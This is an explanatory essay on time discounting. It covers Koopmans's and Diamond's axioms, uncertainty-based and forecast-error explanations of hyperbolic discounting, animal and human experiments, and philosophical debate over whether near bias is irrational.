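Ramsey's method works only for plans that reach Bliss or approach it fast enough. A and B fall short by 7 and 6 in every period, so their total shortfalls are both infinite. In the 1960s several economists developed a method that can rank them. It compares running totals and prefers a stream whose total moves ahead and stays ahead, which B's does from the first period. But some pairs defeat this method too:

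C: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

D: 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

C's running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and D's are 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7. The lead switches every period, so neither stream stays ahead.

### The results of Koopmans and Diamond

Instead of starting with a sum, the economist Tjalling Koopmans started with an agent that can already rank all endless streams. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he assumed that the agent's ranking can be expressed by a numerical score and that it satisfies some simple conditions, or axioms. In plain terms, they are:

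1. **Continuity.** If two streams differ only slightly in every period, their scores are close.
2. **Sensitivity.** A change in the first period alone can make a stream better or worse.
3. **Independence.** How the agent ranks outcomes in the first period doesn't depend on what comes later, and how it ranks later streams doesn't depend on the first period.
4. **Stationarity.** If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
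5. **Bounds.** There is a best stream and a worst stream.

None of these mentions impatience. Koopmans had set out to define impatience precisely, and he was surprised to find that he could derive it.

Independence implies that the score of a stream depends only on the utility of its first outcome and the score of the rest. Stationarity implies that the agent can score the rest with the same rule it uses for the whole stream, so it can apply the rule again to the second outcome, then to the third, and so on.

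The argument is easiest to follow if independence also applies to the first two periods taken together, a stronger condition that Koopmans considered as well. The score can then take the form

V = u_0 + δ × (score of the rest)

Applying this repeatedly gives u_0 + δu_1 + δ²u_2 + …, which is Samuelson's formula.

Continuity then requires δ to be less than 1. If every period's utility rises by 0.001, the score rises by 0.001 × (1 + δ + δ² + …). When δ is 0.9, that increase is 0.01, and a smaller improvement would raise the score by proportionately less. If δ were 1, any such improvement, however small, would raise the score by an infinite amount, so two streams that were almost identical in every period would have scores infinitely far apart. The agent must therefore give each period less weight than the one before. Without the stronger form of independence, Koopmans could prove only that the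 agent is impatient about some streams.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), Peter Diamond showed that no ranking of all infinite streams of utility can treat every period equally and also meet two other conditions. Equal treatment means that swapping the utilities of any two periods leaves a stream exactly as good. The other conditions are that raising utility in one period and lowering it in none always makes a stream better, and that the ranking satisfies a form of continuity.

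A single stream is enough to show the conflict. It starts with 0, followed by a block of rising steps for every whole number from 2 up: 1/2, 1; then 1/3, 2/3, 1; then 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1; and so on. The block for 10 runs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. Suppose the 1 at the end of that block moves to the first period, the block's other values each move one place later, and the 0 from the first period moves to the start of the block. The stream now starts with 1, and the block runs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

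This only rearranges utilities among eleven periods, so by equal treatment the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. But utility in the first period has risen from 0 to 1, and it has fallen by no more than 0.1 in any other period. If the agent uses the block with a thousand steps instead, utility falls by no more than 0.001 in any other period. The agent can get as close as it likes to a stream that gains 1 in the first period and loses nothing in any other by choosing ever longer blocks.

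Continuity implies that the improved stream is also just as good as the original. But it is better in one period and worse in none, so it ought to be better overall. The agent therefore has to give up one of the three conditions.

### How much impatience the axioms support

One way out is to give up equal treatment, which leads to discounting. But an agent could give up continuity instead. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that without Diamond's continuity condition, some rankings treat all periods equally and respond to every improvement. But later work by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can write such a ranking down explicitly. An agent could also accept that it cannot rank every pair of streams, as with C and D.

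An agent needs very little impatience to satisfy all of Koopmans's axioms, because they allow any δ below 1, even 0.999999. With a δ of 0.99, 16 units two periods from now are worth about 15.7 now, so the agent waits for them. The axioms don't favour the discounter's 0.7 over 0.99.

The technical problem does not arise for a single person whose lifespan has a limit, because eighty years of utility, for example, have a finite sum without discounting. Ramsey worked out how much someone with a fixed number of years to live should save while valuing all those years equally. The axioms apply more directly to a nation or a family line that plans for an endless future.

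Henry Sidgwick, quoted in Żuradzki's *Time-biases and Rationality*, had earlier objected that the mere date of an experience is no reason to care about it less. Koopmans's proof does not answer this objection. It shows that an agent with an endless future and a certain kind of orderly ranking must give later periods less weight, whether or not anything about those periods makes them matter less.

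## Why might an agent that values all times equally act as if it did not?

Koopmans's agent discounts because of how it ranks endless streams of utility. But an agent can make the same choices as a discounter while giving every unit of utility equal weight whenever it arrives. The doubtful agent, for example, takes 10 units now instead of 16 in two periods because it thinks the later offer may lapse. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) uses the term "as-if discounting" for the seemingly impatient behaviour of patient agents that forecast badly. The term applies equally well to patient agents in risky circumstances.

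### A known risk

Suppose a woman has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, cares equally about every year she is alive and cares about nothing after her death. She has a 0.95^t chance of being alive in t years, so she makes the same choices as someone who is certain to live for ever and has a discount factor δ of 0.95. Both would value 100 units received in ten years at 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60. If she also cares about her children, she has less reason to discount money that they would inherit.

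Sometimes the reward is at risk rather than the agent. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird that waits by a bush for raspberries to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive at any time and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the blackbird should discount the berries exponentially. Similarly, *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that lenders should charge interest in line with the risk of default. A patient lender who expects 5 per cent of borrowers to default each year and repay nothing needs about 5.3 per cent interest to break even.

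All these agents discount exponentially because the risk stays the same over time. An adult's risk of dying rises with age, so someone who discounts only for mortality should apply a higher discount rate to distant years than to near ones. People in experiments usually do the reverse.

### An unknown risk

Economists use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean discounting steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a patient agent can behave this way if it faces a constant risk whose size it doesn't know.

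For example, suppose a reward is either safe or has a 20 per cent chance of vanishing each year, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. The reward then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting one year. If the agent knew the risk was 10 per cent a year, it would put the chance of the reward lasting ten years at 35 per cent. Since it doesn't know the risk, it should put the chance at (1 + 0.8¹⁰) ÷ 2, or 55 per cent. A reward that has lasted nine years is probably one of the safe ones, so it has only about a 2 per cent chance of vanishing in the tenth.

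Sozou's version allows for every possible level of risk. Let λ be the hazard rate, which is the risk per unit of time. If the agent knows λ, the chance that the reward survives a delay of t is e^(−λt), the continuous counterpart of 0.95^t. If it does not, it has to average over all the values λ might have, weighting each by its probability f(λ):

D(t) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

The integral runs from zero upwards. Now suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k). Low risks are then more probable than high ones, and

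D(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

With a k of 0.1 per year, a reward ten years away has a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With a known risk of 0.1 per year, its weight would be e^(−1) = 0.37. At thirty years, the two weights are 0.25 and 0.05. The agent's discount rate is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent after ten years and 2.5 per cent after thirty. Any uncertainty about a constant risk makes the discount rate fall with delay, but only an exponential distribution over the risk gives exactly this curve.

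Cavatorta and Groom (2019) describe a related effect in people who doubt a promise of later payment. These people's discount rate falls as the wait gets longer, which the paper treats as an addition to any pure time preference. Sozou's *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* excludes any dislike of waiting by assuming that a delayed reward is worth its size times the chance of getting it. His derivation therefore shows that patient agents could discount hyperbolically, but not that people who do so are patient.

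Hyperbolic discounters can change their choice when both rewards move further away. An agent with a k of 0.5 per period, offered 10 units now or 16 in two periods, values the 16 at 16/(1 + 1) = 8, so it takes the 10. If both rewards are four periods further off, it values the 10 at 10/(1 + 2) = 3.3 and the 16 at 16/(1 + 3) = 4, so it plans to wait for the 16.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's agent will not give up this plan when the 10 comes within reach. If both offers still stand after four periods, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low. Its average estimate of the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.17, so the 16 is now worth 16/(1 + 0.33) = 12 and the agent still prefers it to the 10. An agent with the discount function 1/(1 + 0.5t) in its objective would value the 16 at 8 again and switch to the 10. Either kind of agent could make the same choices on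 any one day, so telling them apart requires observing their choices over time.

### What an agent learns by waiting

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain why people and animals do switch, as when people save for Christmas early in the year but then spend the money on a summer holiday. In their model, the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive.

In a simple version, the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 10 units and the blackberries 11.5. Crows have a 30 per cent chance each day of stripping whichever bush the bird is watching. The raspberries have a 30 per cent chance of ripening tomorrow, and otherwise ripen the day after. The blackberries have a 30 per cent chance of ripening on each of the next two days and a 40 per cent chance of ripening on the third.

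Today, the raspberries are worth 10 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.49) = 5.5 and the blackberries are worth 11.5 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.343) = 5.7, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If nothing has ripened or been eaten by tomorrow, the raspberries will certainly ripen the day after, so they will then be worth 7. The blackberries may still take two more days and will be worth only 6.7, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

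The bird's values haven't changed, and it gains by switching. The blackberries appealed to it partly because they might ripen early, and that is now less likely. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit such situations. In unusual situations, such as an experiment in which rewards always come exactly on time, the same urges can lead an animal to switch when it should not.

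People may also have good reason to stop waiting for a reward that could come at any moment. Gabaix and Laibson credit the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable with this explanation of why people give up partway through a wait. For example, a man can walk home in 30 minutes or take a bus. There is an 80 per cent chance that the bus will come within 10 minutes and a 20 per cent chance that it has broken down, in which case a replacement will arrive in an hour. His expected wait is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes, so he waits. If no bus has come after 10 minutes, he knows it has broken down and that he would have to wait another 50, so he walks, though an observer might think he had run out of patience.

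How long an agent should wait also depends on what else it could do with the time. Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017), in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, asked 50 people who had fasted to wait for money that arrived after unpredictable delays. Participants gave up sooner in blocks where they could earn money at a higher rate. This makes sense even for a patient person, who forgoes more money by waiting when the next reward is likely to come quickly. Participants also gave up sooner after a sugary drink than after water, which is harder to explain by the value of their time.

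Trust affects waiting too. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* reports an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds could eat one marshmallow or wait up to 15 minutes for a second. Children in a baseline group waited about 12 minutes on average. Children in two other groups first encountered someone who failed to keep commitments. They waited about 9 minutes if the failure had a bad outcome and about 6½ if it had a good one. The reward was the same for every group, so the difference probably came from what the children believed about promises. Four-year-olds also waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds, but the experiment doesn't show whether they trusted the promise more, had more self-control or cared more about the second marshmallow.

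### When looking one step ahead is enough

In all these cases, the agent looks ahead and finds a reason not to wait. In other problems, a patient agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

Consider an investor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth in 30 years' time. Every year she puts a share f of her wealth into an asset that is equally likely to double or to halve in value, and keeps the rest in cash. If g_1 is the factor by which her wealth grows in the first year, g_2 the factor for the second year and so on, then

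log W_30 = log W_0 + log g_1 + log g_2 + … + log g_30

Her choice this year affects only g_1, so she should maximise the expected value of log g_1, which is ½ log(1 + f) + ½ log(1 − f/2). This is highest when f is one half. Planning all 30 years in detail would give the same answer, so she can look just one year ahead even though her objective gives no weight to anything before year 30.

The result holds only if she can move her money every year at no cost, she neither adds nor withdraws any, and her investments do not affect her later opportunities. If it cost 5 per cent to sell the asset, her holdings this year would limit what she could profitably do next year, and she would have to look further ahead. The result also depends on her using the logarithm of her wealth. If she maximised the expected square root instead, she could still ignore later years when each year's returns were independent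 of the last, but not in general when this year's returns contained information about next year's.

Foraging is another example. Suppose an animal finds food in patches. It takes 8 seconds to travel to a new patch and 2 more to gather the first 10 units there. The animal can then leave, or stay another 5 seconds for 6 more units. Under a short-sighted rule, it picks the option with the higher rate of reward up to the next meal. That rate is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 units a second for staying and 10 ÷ 10 = 1 for leaving, so the animal stays. In the long run, an animal that always stays gets 16 units every 15 seconds, or 1.07 a second, and one that always leaves gets 1. The short-sighted rule always gives the right answer in a problem of this form, because extra food raises a cycle's average rate only if it comes at a rate above that average.

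Now suppose an experimenter offers the same animal 10 units after 2 seconds or 16 units after 7 seconds, followed either way by a pause of 8 seconds before the next choice. The amounts and times are the same as in the patches, so the 16 is still better in the long run. But the animal's rule leaves out the pause, because it now comes after the food, so the animal compares 10 ÷ 2 = 5 with 16 ÷ 7 = 2.3 and takes the 10. A patient animal can therefore look very impatient in a laboratory because it follows a rule that works well in the wild.

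### Do animals only misunderstand the task?

Some experiments support this explanation. Gabaix and Laibson describe a study in which monkeys chose between earlier and later rewards on a computer and appeared to discount by 10 per cent a second. At that rate, a reward one minute away would keep less than 0.2 per cent of its weight. When the same monkeys faced a similar problem presented as a foraging task, they hardly discounted at all. Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden, who ran the study, concluded that the monkeys had trouble understanding the structure of the first task.

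Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, tested this conclusion more closely. Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press in the same patch gave less than the one before. To reach a fresh patch, a rat had to poke its nose into the back of the box and wait. A rat maximizing its long-run reward would leave a patch once the reward rate there fell below the average rate available elsewhere, counting travel time.

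The rats generally behaved as if they understood this. They stayed longer in richer patches, and when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10 they made about 1.9 more presses before leaving. But in the same experiment they stayed about 3.4 presses longer than was best for them.

To find out why, Kane and colleagues changed when the delay came but kept its total length the same. In one condition, the rats got their reward at once and then waited about 13 seconds. In the other, they waited 3 seconds before the reward and about 10 afterwards. The rats earned at the same rate either way, yet they left about 2.3 presses earlier when part of the wait came before the reward. They seem to have valued a reward less when it came even 3 seconds late.

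An animal that ignored time after a reward would do the same, so Kane and colleagues gave a second group of eight rats a pause of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. The rats left about 1.4 presses earlier with the longer pause, as they should have. They overstayed by similar amounts in both conditions, which would be surprising if they were underestimating the pause.

These eight rats then chose between a small reward after 1 second and a reward up to three times as large after 1 to 6 seconds. In one version of the task, waiting longer for the larger reward lowered a rat's overall rate of reward. In the other, the pause after the reward shortened to compensate, so avoiding the wait gained the rat nothing. Delay still made the rats less likely to choose the larger reward in the second version, though the effect was about a third weaker.

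Kane and colleagues found that a model with extra weight on immediate rewards fitted the rats' behaviour across all the tasks better than rival models, including one based on misjudged time. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for rats. The experiments used only sixteen animals and delays of a few seconds, so they provide little evidence about how people weigh delays of years. A good fit also doesn't explain why immediate rewards carry extra weight.

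### Noisy forecasts

A patient agent that faces no risk can still act impatiently if it forecasts distant events less accurately than near ones. Forecasting errors make its choices more random, and Gabaix and Laibson showed that these errors can also make it favour earlier rewards, even if its forecasts are right on average.

Gabaix and Laibson's agent has a general idea of how good a kind of event usually is, such as a trip to Philadelphia. These prior beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean µ and variance σ_u². When the agent imagines a particular trip, it gets a signal s equal to the trip's true utility u plus a random error. They assume that the error is zero on average and that its variance, σ_ε²t, grows with the delay t.

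The agent is Bayesian, which means that it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. It should therefore combine the signal with its prior beliefs, giving each a weight in proportion to its precision, or one divided by its variance. The weight on the signal is

D(t) = (1/σ_ε²t) ÷ (1/σ_ε²t + 1/σ_u²) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α = σ_ε²/σ_u². The agent's best estimate is then µ + D(t)(s − µ). If µ is 0, the estimate is D(t) × s, which on average equals D(t) × u. This looks exactly like discounted utility.

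The agent lowers high forecasts because they are often the result of upward errors. Suppose that rewards of some kind average 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and that α is 0.5. When the agent imagines a reward two periods away and gets a signal of 16, its best estimate is 16/(1 + 1) = 8. This doesn't undervalue the future, because rewards at that distance that look like 16 to the agent average 8.

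With these figures, an observer who knows that this reward is worth 16 sees the agent take 10 now about 66 per cent of the time. The agent sometimes waits because its signals vary. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an economist who knew the true utilities, and assumed that the agent foresaw them too, would recover the as-if discount function, here 1/(1 + 0.5t), and mistake it for a preference.

Gabaix and Laibson's curve has the same form as Sozou's, with α in place of k, but their agent is unsure how good the reward will be, whereas Sozou's is unsure whether it will get the reward. The table compares these two agents with a third whose objective contains the same hyperbolic discount function. All three value the reward of 16 at 8 on average. In the last column, each agent first chooses when both rewards are four periods further away, then may choose again when the reward of 10 is due.

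| Agent | Gets a guarantee that the 16 will arrive | Learns exactly how good the 16 will be | Chooses early, then chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 | Picks the 16, then switches to the 10 |
| Sozou's agent | Waits | Takes the 10 | Picks the 16 and keeps to it |
| Gabaix and Laibson's agent | Usually takes the 10 | Waits | Picks the 16 slightly more often than not, then usually takes the 10 |

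The shape of the curve depends on assumptions about the errors and the prior mean, µ. If the variance of the errors grew exponentially with delay, the agent would discount exponentially, though Gabaix and Laibson think this unlikely. The prior mean matters more, because estimates shrink towards zero only if µ is near zero. If rewards of this kind usually gave 20 units, the agent would estimate the 16-unit reward at 18 on average and would tend to wait for it. Gabaix and Laibson call this "anti-discounting". They argue that µ will often be close to zero, partly because people meet both good and bad events and partly because pleasant events take time that people could spend on something else.

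### Experience, time to think and commitment

If impatience comes from poor forecasts, it should decrease when forecasts improve. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will act more patiently in areas they know well and when they have more time to think. They also predict that the same person will be patient in some areas and impatient in others, because a person's skill at forecasting varies by area.

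They cite several kinds of evidence for these predictions. People with higher scores on intelligence tests tend to discount less, and how much a person discounts in one kind of decision is only weakly related to how much they discount in another. In one experiment, Alex Imas and colleagues asked people to divide a tedious task between now and later. People who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently than those who decided at once, and the two groups' measured discounting differed by 16 percentage points. In another experiment, older workers who learned how much their pensions would grow if they retired later were four percentage points more likely to be working a year afterwards.

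Most of this evidence fits other explanations too. Extra time may help people forecast, but it may also let a temptation fade. More intelligent people may forecast better, make fewer mistakes in arithmetic or care more about the future. The pension study is stronger evidence, because information about future payments should not change the mind of someone who already understood them and had decided they came too late to matter.

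The model also implies that nobody will pay to restrict their own later choices, because an agent that expects to know more later has good reason to keep its options open. Someone who expects to give in to temptation, however, may want to remove it, as people do when they put holiday savings into accounts that are hard to withdraw from. Gabaix and Laibson report that people in experiments usually show only a weak desire for such commitments and pay little or nothing for them.

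*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) uses the same contrast to study why people who say they value privacy give away personal data for very little. In an online experiment, Cofone compared demand for committing in advance with demand for the freedom to change one's mind. Demand for flexibility was higher, and Cofone takes this as evidence that people are responding to uncertainty about the risks rather than giving in to temptation.

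A lack of demand for commitment can't settle the question, however, because people who don't realise they will give in to temptation see no reason to restrict their future choices. Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that their agents act like these naive discounters in this respect.

### The same mistakes without a delay

In an experiment about money, people may misjudge how much a later payment is worth to them even if they know exactly what they will get and when, because discounting an amount repeatedly over a delay is hard arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether this difficulty alone could produce the hyperbolic pattern.

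The researchers gave 500 people two kinds of task, 18 of each. In the delay tasks, people compared a later payment of around $40 to $52 with each of several smaller, earlier ones, to find the earlier amount they thought equally good. The later payments were up to seven years away. The choices were hypothetical, and people were told to assume that they were certain to be paid.

The other tasks, called mirrors, involved no delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, people had to value "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 per cent. They could receive the result immediately in real money. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, whatever someone thinks about the future. For $50 shrunk 84 times, the mirror of a seven-year delay, it is $1.62.

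People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued payments that shrank many times. Their answers changed too little as the number of steps increased, as if they had started from a middling value and adjusted too little. Converted into yearly discount rates, these mistakes look like hyperbolic discounting. In the delay tasks, the average yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps, or 86 per cent as much.

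People who valued shrunken payments highly also tended to value delayed payments highly. The correlation was 0.34, which is high for research on discounting but leaves most of the variation between people's choices unexplained.

Enke and colleagues then looked for signs of error in ordinary choices about delay. They gave 645 people 12 delay tasks, repeated two of them, and asked people after each task how certain they were that their answer reflected what they preferred. People expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and gave different answers to 60 per cent of the repeated tasks. When they were certain and consistent, their discount rates fell with delay only a tenth as fast as in their other decisions. The researchers infer that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. The results were similar when another 500 people made choices about real food-delivery vouchers.

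The 90 per cent figure comes from comparing decisions that may differ in other ways. For example, people with simple, steady preferences may find it easier to be certain. But Enke and colleagues also made the tasks harder on purpose. They gave 302 people 25 seconds for each task and wrote either the amounts or the dates as sums, so that $40 became "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12". People became less certain and less consistent, and their choices became more hyperbolic. Since the extra difficulty did not alter anyone's preferences, these changes must have come from mistakes.

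The mirrors also count against explanations based on foresight. Valuing $50 shrunk 12 times doesn't require imagining the future, so the growing noise in Gabaix and Laibson's model can explain the mistakes there only if it comes from the calculation. Enke and colleagues suggest that people have difficulty combining several pieces of information into one value, and that valuing delayed payments is just one case of this.

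In *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, Wang (2026) proposes a different limit, a fixed amount of attention that people divide among all the periods when they evaluate a series of rewards. Larger rewards attract more attention, and rewards that get less attention count for less. Someone offered £30 today and £20 in a month might think a good deal about the £30, but would hardly notice the £30 if the later sum rose to £3,020.

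Wang usually assumes that people also discount exponentially to begin with, but the formula allows them to start with equal weights for all periods. In that case, a single reward with utility u after t empty periods has the weight

w = e^(u/λ) ÷ (t + e^(u/λ)) = 1/(1 + kt), where k = e^(−u/λ)

Here λ measures how hard it is to shift attention. The curve is hyperbolic again, and k is smaller for larger rewards, so people would discount those less. Eye-tracking experiments support the general idea that attention affects choices about time, though most of them involved single rewards, and Wang's paper contains no new experiment. If the theory is right, someone's measured discount rate depends partly on what else is on offer.

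### How much impatience is left?

Risk, poor forecasts, arithmetic mistakes and limited attention can each produce a hyperbolic discount curve in the choices of someone with no pure time preference. An economist who finds such a curve therefore has little reason to build it directly into the person's objective. Enke and colleagues give good reason to think that mistakes cause most of the curvature in choices about money.

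Some of the change in impatience over time does not come from difficulty with the arithmetic. Enke and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pair of payments after delaying both by four or six months. The gap between the payments stayed the same, so the arithmetic was no harder. People's annual discount rate was about 3 to 4 percentage points lower when both payments were in the future. This effect was no stronger in people who doubted their answers, and it was reversed in the mirrors. The effect looks like a real preference for immediate rewards, though a much smaller one than economists would infer from the shape of the whole discount curve.

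The curvature is also separate from how much people discount overall. In the mirrors, the researchers told people to shrink each payment by 4 per cent a step, and a standard statistical model recovered a factor of 0.96 from their answers, so the errors bent the curve without much affecting this estimate. The researchers had chosen 4 per cent because it matched the average monthly discounting in the delay tasks, where nobody had told people to discount. A monthly rate of 4 per cent comes to about 39 per cent a year.

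The instructions set the discounting in the mirrors, so mistakes made there can't explain this figure. People who were confident of their answers in the delay tasks still discounted, and did so almost exponentially, like the discounter with a δ of 0.7.

Known risks are far too small to explain the discount. Few people of working age have close to a 39 per cent chance of dying within a year, and the researchers told participants to treat the payments as certain. Some may have doubted this or applied habits learned from less reliable promises. Others may have needed the money sooner or expected to be richer later. Choices about money are also a poor guide to pure time preference, because someone who can borrow or save needn't spend a payment when it arrives. A 39 per cent discount on money could therefore go with a much smaller discount on utility, or with none. The experiments by Enke and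 colleagues don't separate these possibilities, so their results remain compatible with a substantial pure time preference.

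## Is it arbitrary to care less about later benefits?

The discounter faces no risk, knows exactly what the 16 units will be worth to it and makes no mistake in the arithmetic. It takes the 10 because the 16 comes later. Philosophers call a pure time preference for nearer benefits and more distant harms "near bias", and most of them think it irrational. But the discounter chooses the right means to its end, so it can be irrational only if the end is irrational. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, denied that an end could be irrational.

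### Hume on reason and desire

Hume held that people use reason to find out what is true, including which means lead to which ends, but that the ends come from their desires. A desire is not true or false, so reasoning can correct it only by correcting a belief behind it. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", a line Parfit quotes in *Rationality and Time* (1984).

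On Hume's view, the discounter has made no mistake. The word "acknowledged" means that this view doesn't cover the one-step planner, which hasn't seen the greater good.

Hume nevertheless called the pull of nearer goods a "natural infirmity". When he planned something a year ahead, he always resolved to choose the greater good, whether it came sooner or later. As the time approached, a new inclination towards the nearer good made the resolution hard to keep, and he thought he might well regret this. The two passages are consistent. Someone who regrets giving in has a steady desire for the greater good but acts on a passing desire for the nearer one. Hume can call that a weakness by the person's own standards without calling it a failure of reason.

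The discounter doesn't have this weakness. Offered 10 units in a year or 16 units two periods after that, it still prefers the 10, because the extra year shrinks both values in the same proportion. It therefore never makes the resolution that Hume had trouble keeping. Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. Like the discounter, he has no wish to be different. He knows the facts and thinks clearly, and he would put off an hour of pain today even if he had to suffer ten hours next year instead.

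### The argument from arbitrariness

The opposing tradition is much older than Hume. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces it to Plato, who recommended an "art of measurement" to overcome the urge to discount the distant future. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who looks at a person's life from outside and sees her present and future at nearly the same distance. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that people's feelings next year should matter to them as much as their feelings in the next minute, if they could be equally sure of both.

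John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people may give a later benefit less weight if it is less likely to arrive or if they will be less able to enjoy it, but not simply because it is later. Żuradzki quotes him as saying that the importance a person gives to each part of her life should also stay the same as she moves through it.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent should care more about one benefit than another only if some difference between them gives it a reason to.
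2. Two benefits in the same life can be equally large and equally certain, and differ only in when they come.
3. When a benefit comes makes no difference to how good it is at the time.
4. The difference in time therefore gives the agent no reason to care less about the later benefit.
5. An agent that cares less about it anyway, because it is later, is drawing an arbitrary distinction, which is irrational.

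The conclusion that equal benefits at different times in a life deserve equal weight is called temporal neutrality. By this argument, the 16 units will be worth 16 to the discounter when they arrive, and a two-period wait is no reason to count them as 7.84.

Parfit thought the third step was by far the best objection to near bias, but he pointed out that a self-interested person cannot use it. Such a person gives a stranger's pain less weight than his own, even though a pain hurts no less when someone else feels it. Proximus can ask why he may not consider when a pain is felt if the self-interested person may consider who feels it. The self-interested person might answer, correctly, that a difference between people is not the same as a difference between times, but this doesn't show that only one of them matters.

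This reply is not a problem for a utilitarian, who gives everyone's happiness equal weight and can apply the third step to people as well as times. Anyone less impartial needs a further reason to treat his own later pleasures as more important than a stranger's. The obvious reason is that he will have them himself, though philosophers dispute how much that matters.

Meghan Sullivan's book *Time Biases* (2018) adds a second principle to non-arbitrariness. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the principle is that a rational agent always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. The discounter seems to violate this principle, since its life contains 6 units less than it could have.

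Parfit had already given two answers to arguments of this kind. First, an attitude such as grief can be bad for someone without being irrational. Second, Proximus would not accept that the best choice is the one that gives him most over his whole life, because that standard already counts all times equally.

Temporal neutrality is hard to prove to someone who doesn't find it obvious. In LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?*, a philosopher who accepts the principle, as Sidgwick and Rawls did, calls it "especially difficult to argue for".

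### Indifference to future Tuesdays

If Hume was right, no end is irrational, however strange. Parfit tests this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a famous example, which Latham and colleagues (2024) retell in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He knows that Tuesdays aren't special and that he will mind the pain as much as anyone when the day comes. He would accept ten hours of agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday.

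The man has made no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants. If he is irrational, his ends must be at fault, and Hume's view is too permissive. A follower of Hume can reply that the man is merely odd. That reply is consistent, but it means that until Tuesday arrives, the man has no reason to avoid the agony.

Latham and colleagues think near bias seems arbitrary in much the same way, because it too gives weight to mere position in time. Defenders of near bias can point to several differences.

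Nearness usually matters because people have less time to prepare for a near event and can be more certain that it will happen, while "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. This helps to explain why near bias is common and indifference to Tuesdays is unheard of. But it does not justify the discounting here, because the discounter has no doubt about the 16 and nothing to prepare for.

The man also cares fully about a pain just before midnight on Monday and not at all about one just after. In this respect he is more like the agent with a cut-off in its objective than the discounter, whose weights fall gradually, so that similar delays get similar weights. But his attitude would be just as baffling without the abrupt change, for example if his concern faded gradually from Sunday evening, reached zero at noon on Tuesday and recovered by Thursday.

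Another difference is that many people stand by their near bias when they think about it. Parfit mentions the mounting excitement in a theatre as the lights go down, which few would call irrational. But he was wary of appeals to intuition on either side. Moralists had taught for over two thousand years that it is irrational for people to do what they know will be worse for them, so philosophers who find near bias obviously irrational may only be repeating what they learned.

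These differences make near bias easier to understand than indifference to Tuesdays, but none of them is a reason to prefer 10 units to 16.

### Is a reason necessary?

The philosophers Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argued in 2011 that near bias may not need a reason. They suggested that even if time is not a rational ground for a preference, it may be a neutral one. In that case, a person is permitted but not required to have the preference.

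In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene explains that Lowry and Peterson use "grounds" for the considerations that lead someone to a preference. They accept that some grounds are irrational, such as when a person prefers a cheap fish-and-chip shop because it is more likely to give her food poisoning, and can offer no further reason. A ground can also be neutral. Someone choosing between two identical mugs on a shelf may take the one on the left because it is on the left, and nobody would call her irrational.

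This is a good defence of someone who prefers 10 units now to 10 units later, but it is less clear that it helps the discounter, which gives up 6 units by not waiting. A neutral ground carries no weight, so it can break a tie but cannot outweigh a reason on the other side. If the mug on the left costs £6 more, its position is a poor reason for buying it. Defenders of the discounter could say that 6 extra units give it a reason to wait only to the extent that it cares about them now. But then they are relying on Hume's view, which permits near bias without appeal to neutral grounds.

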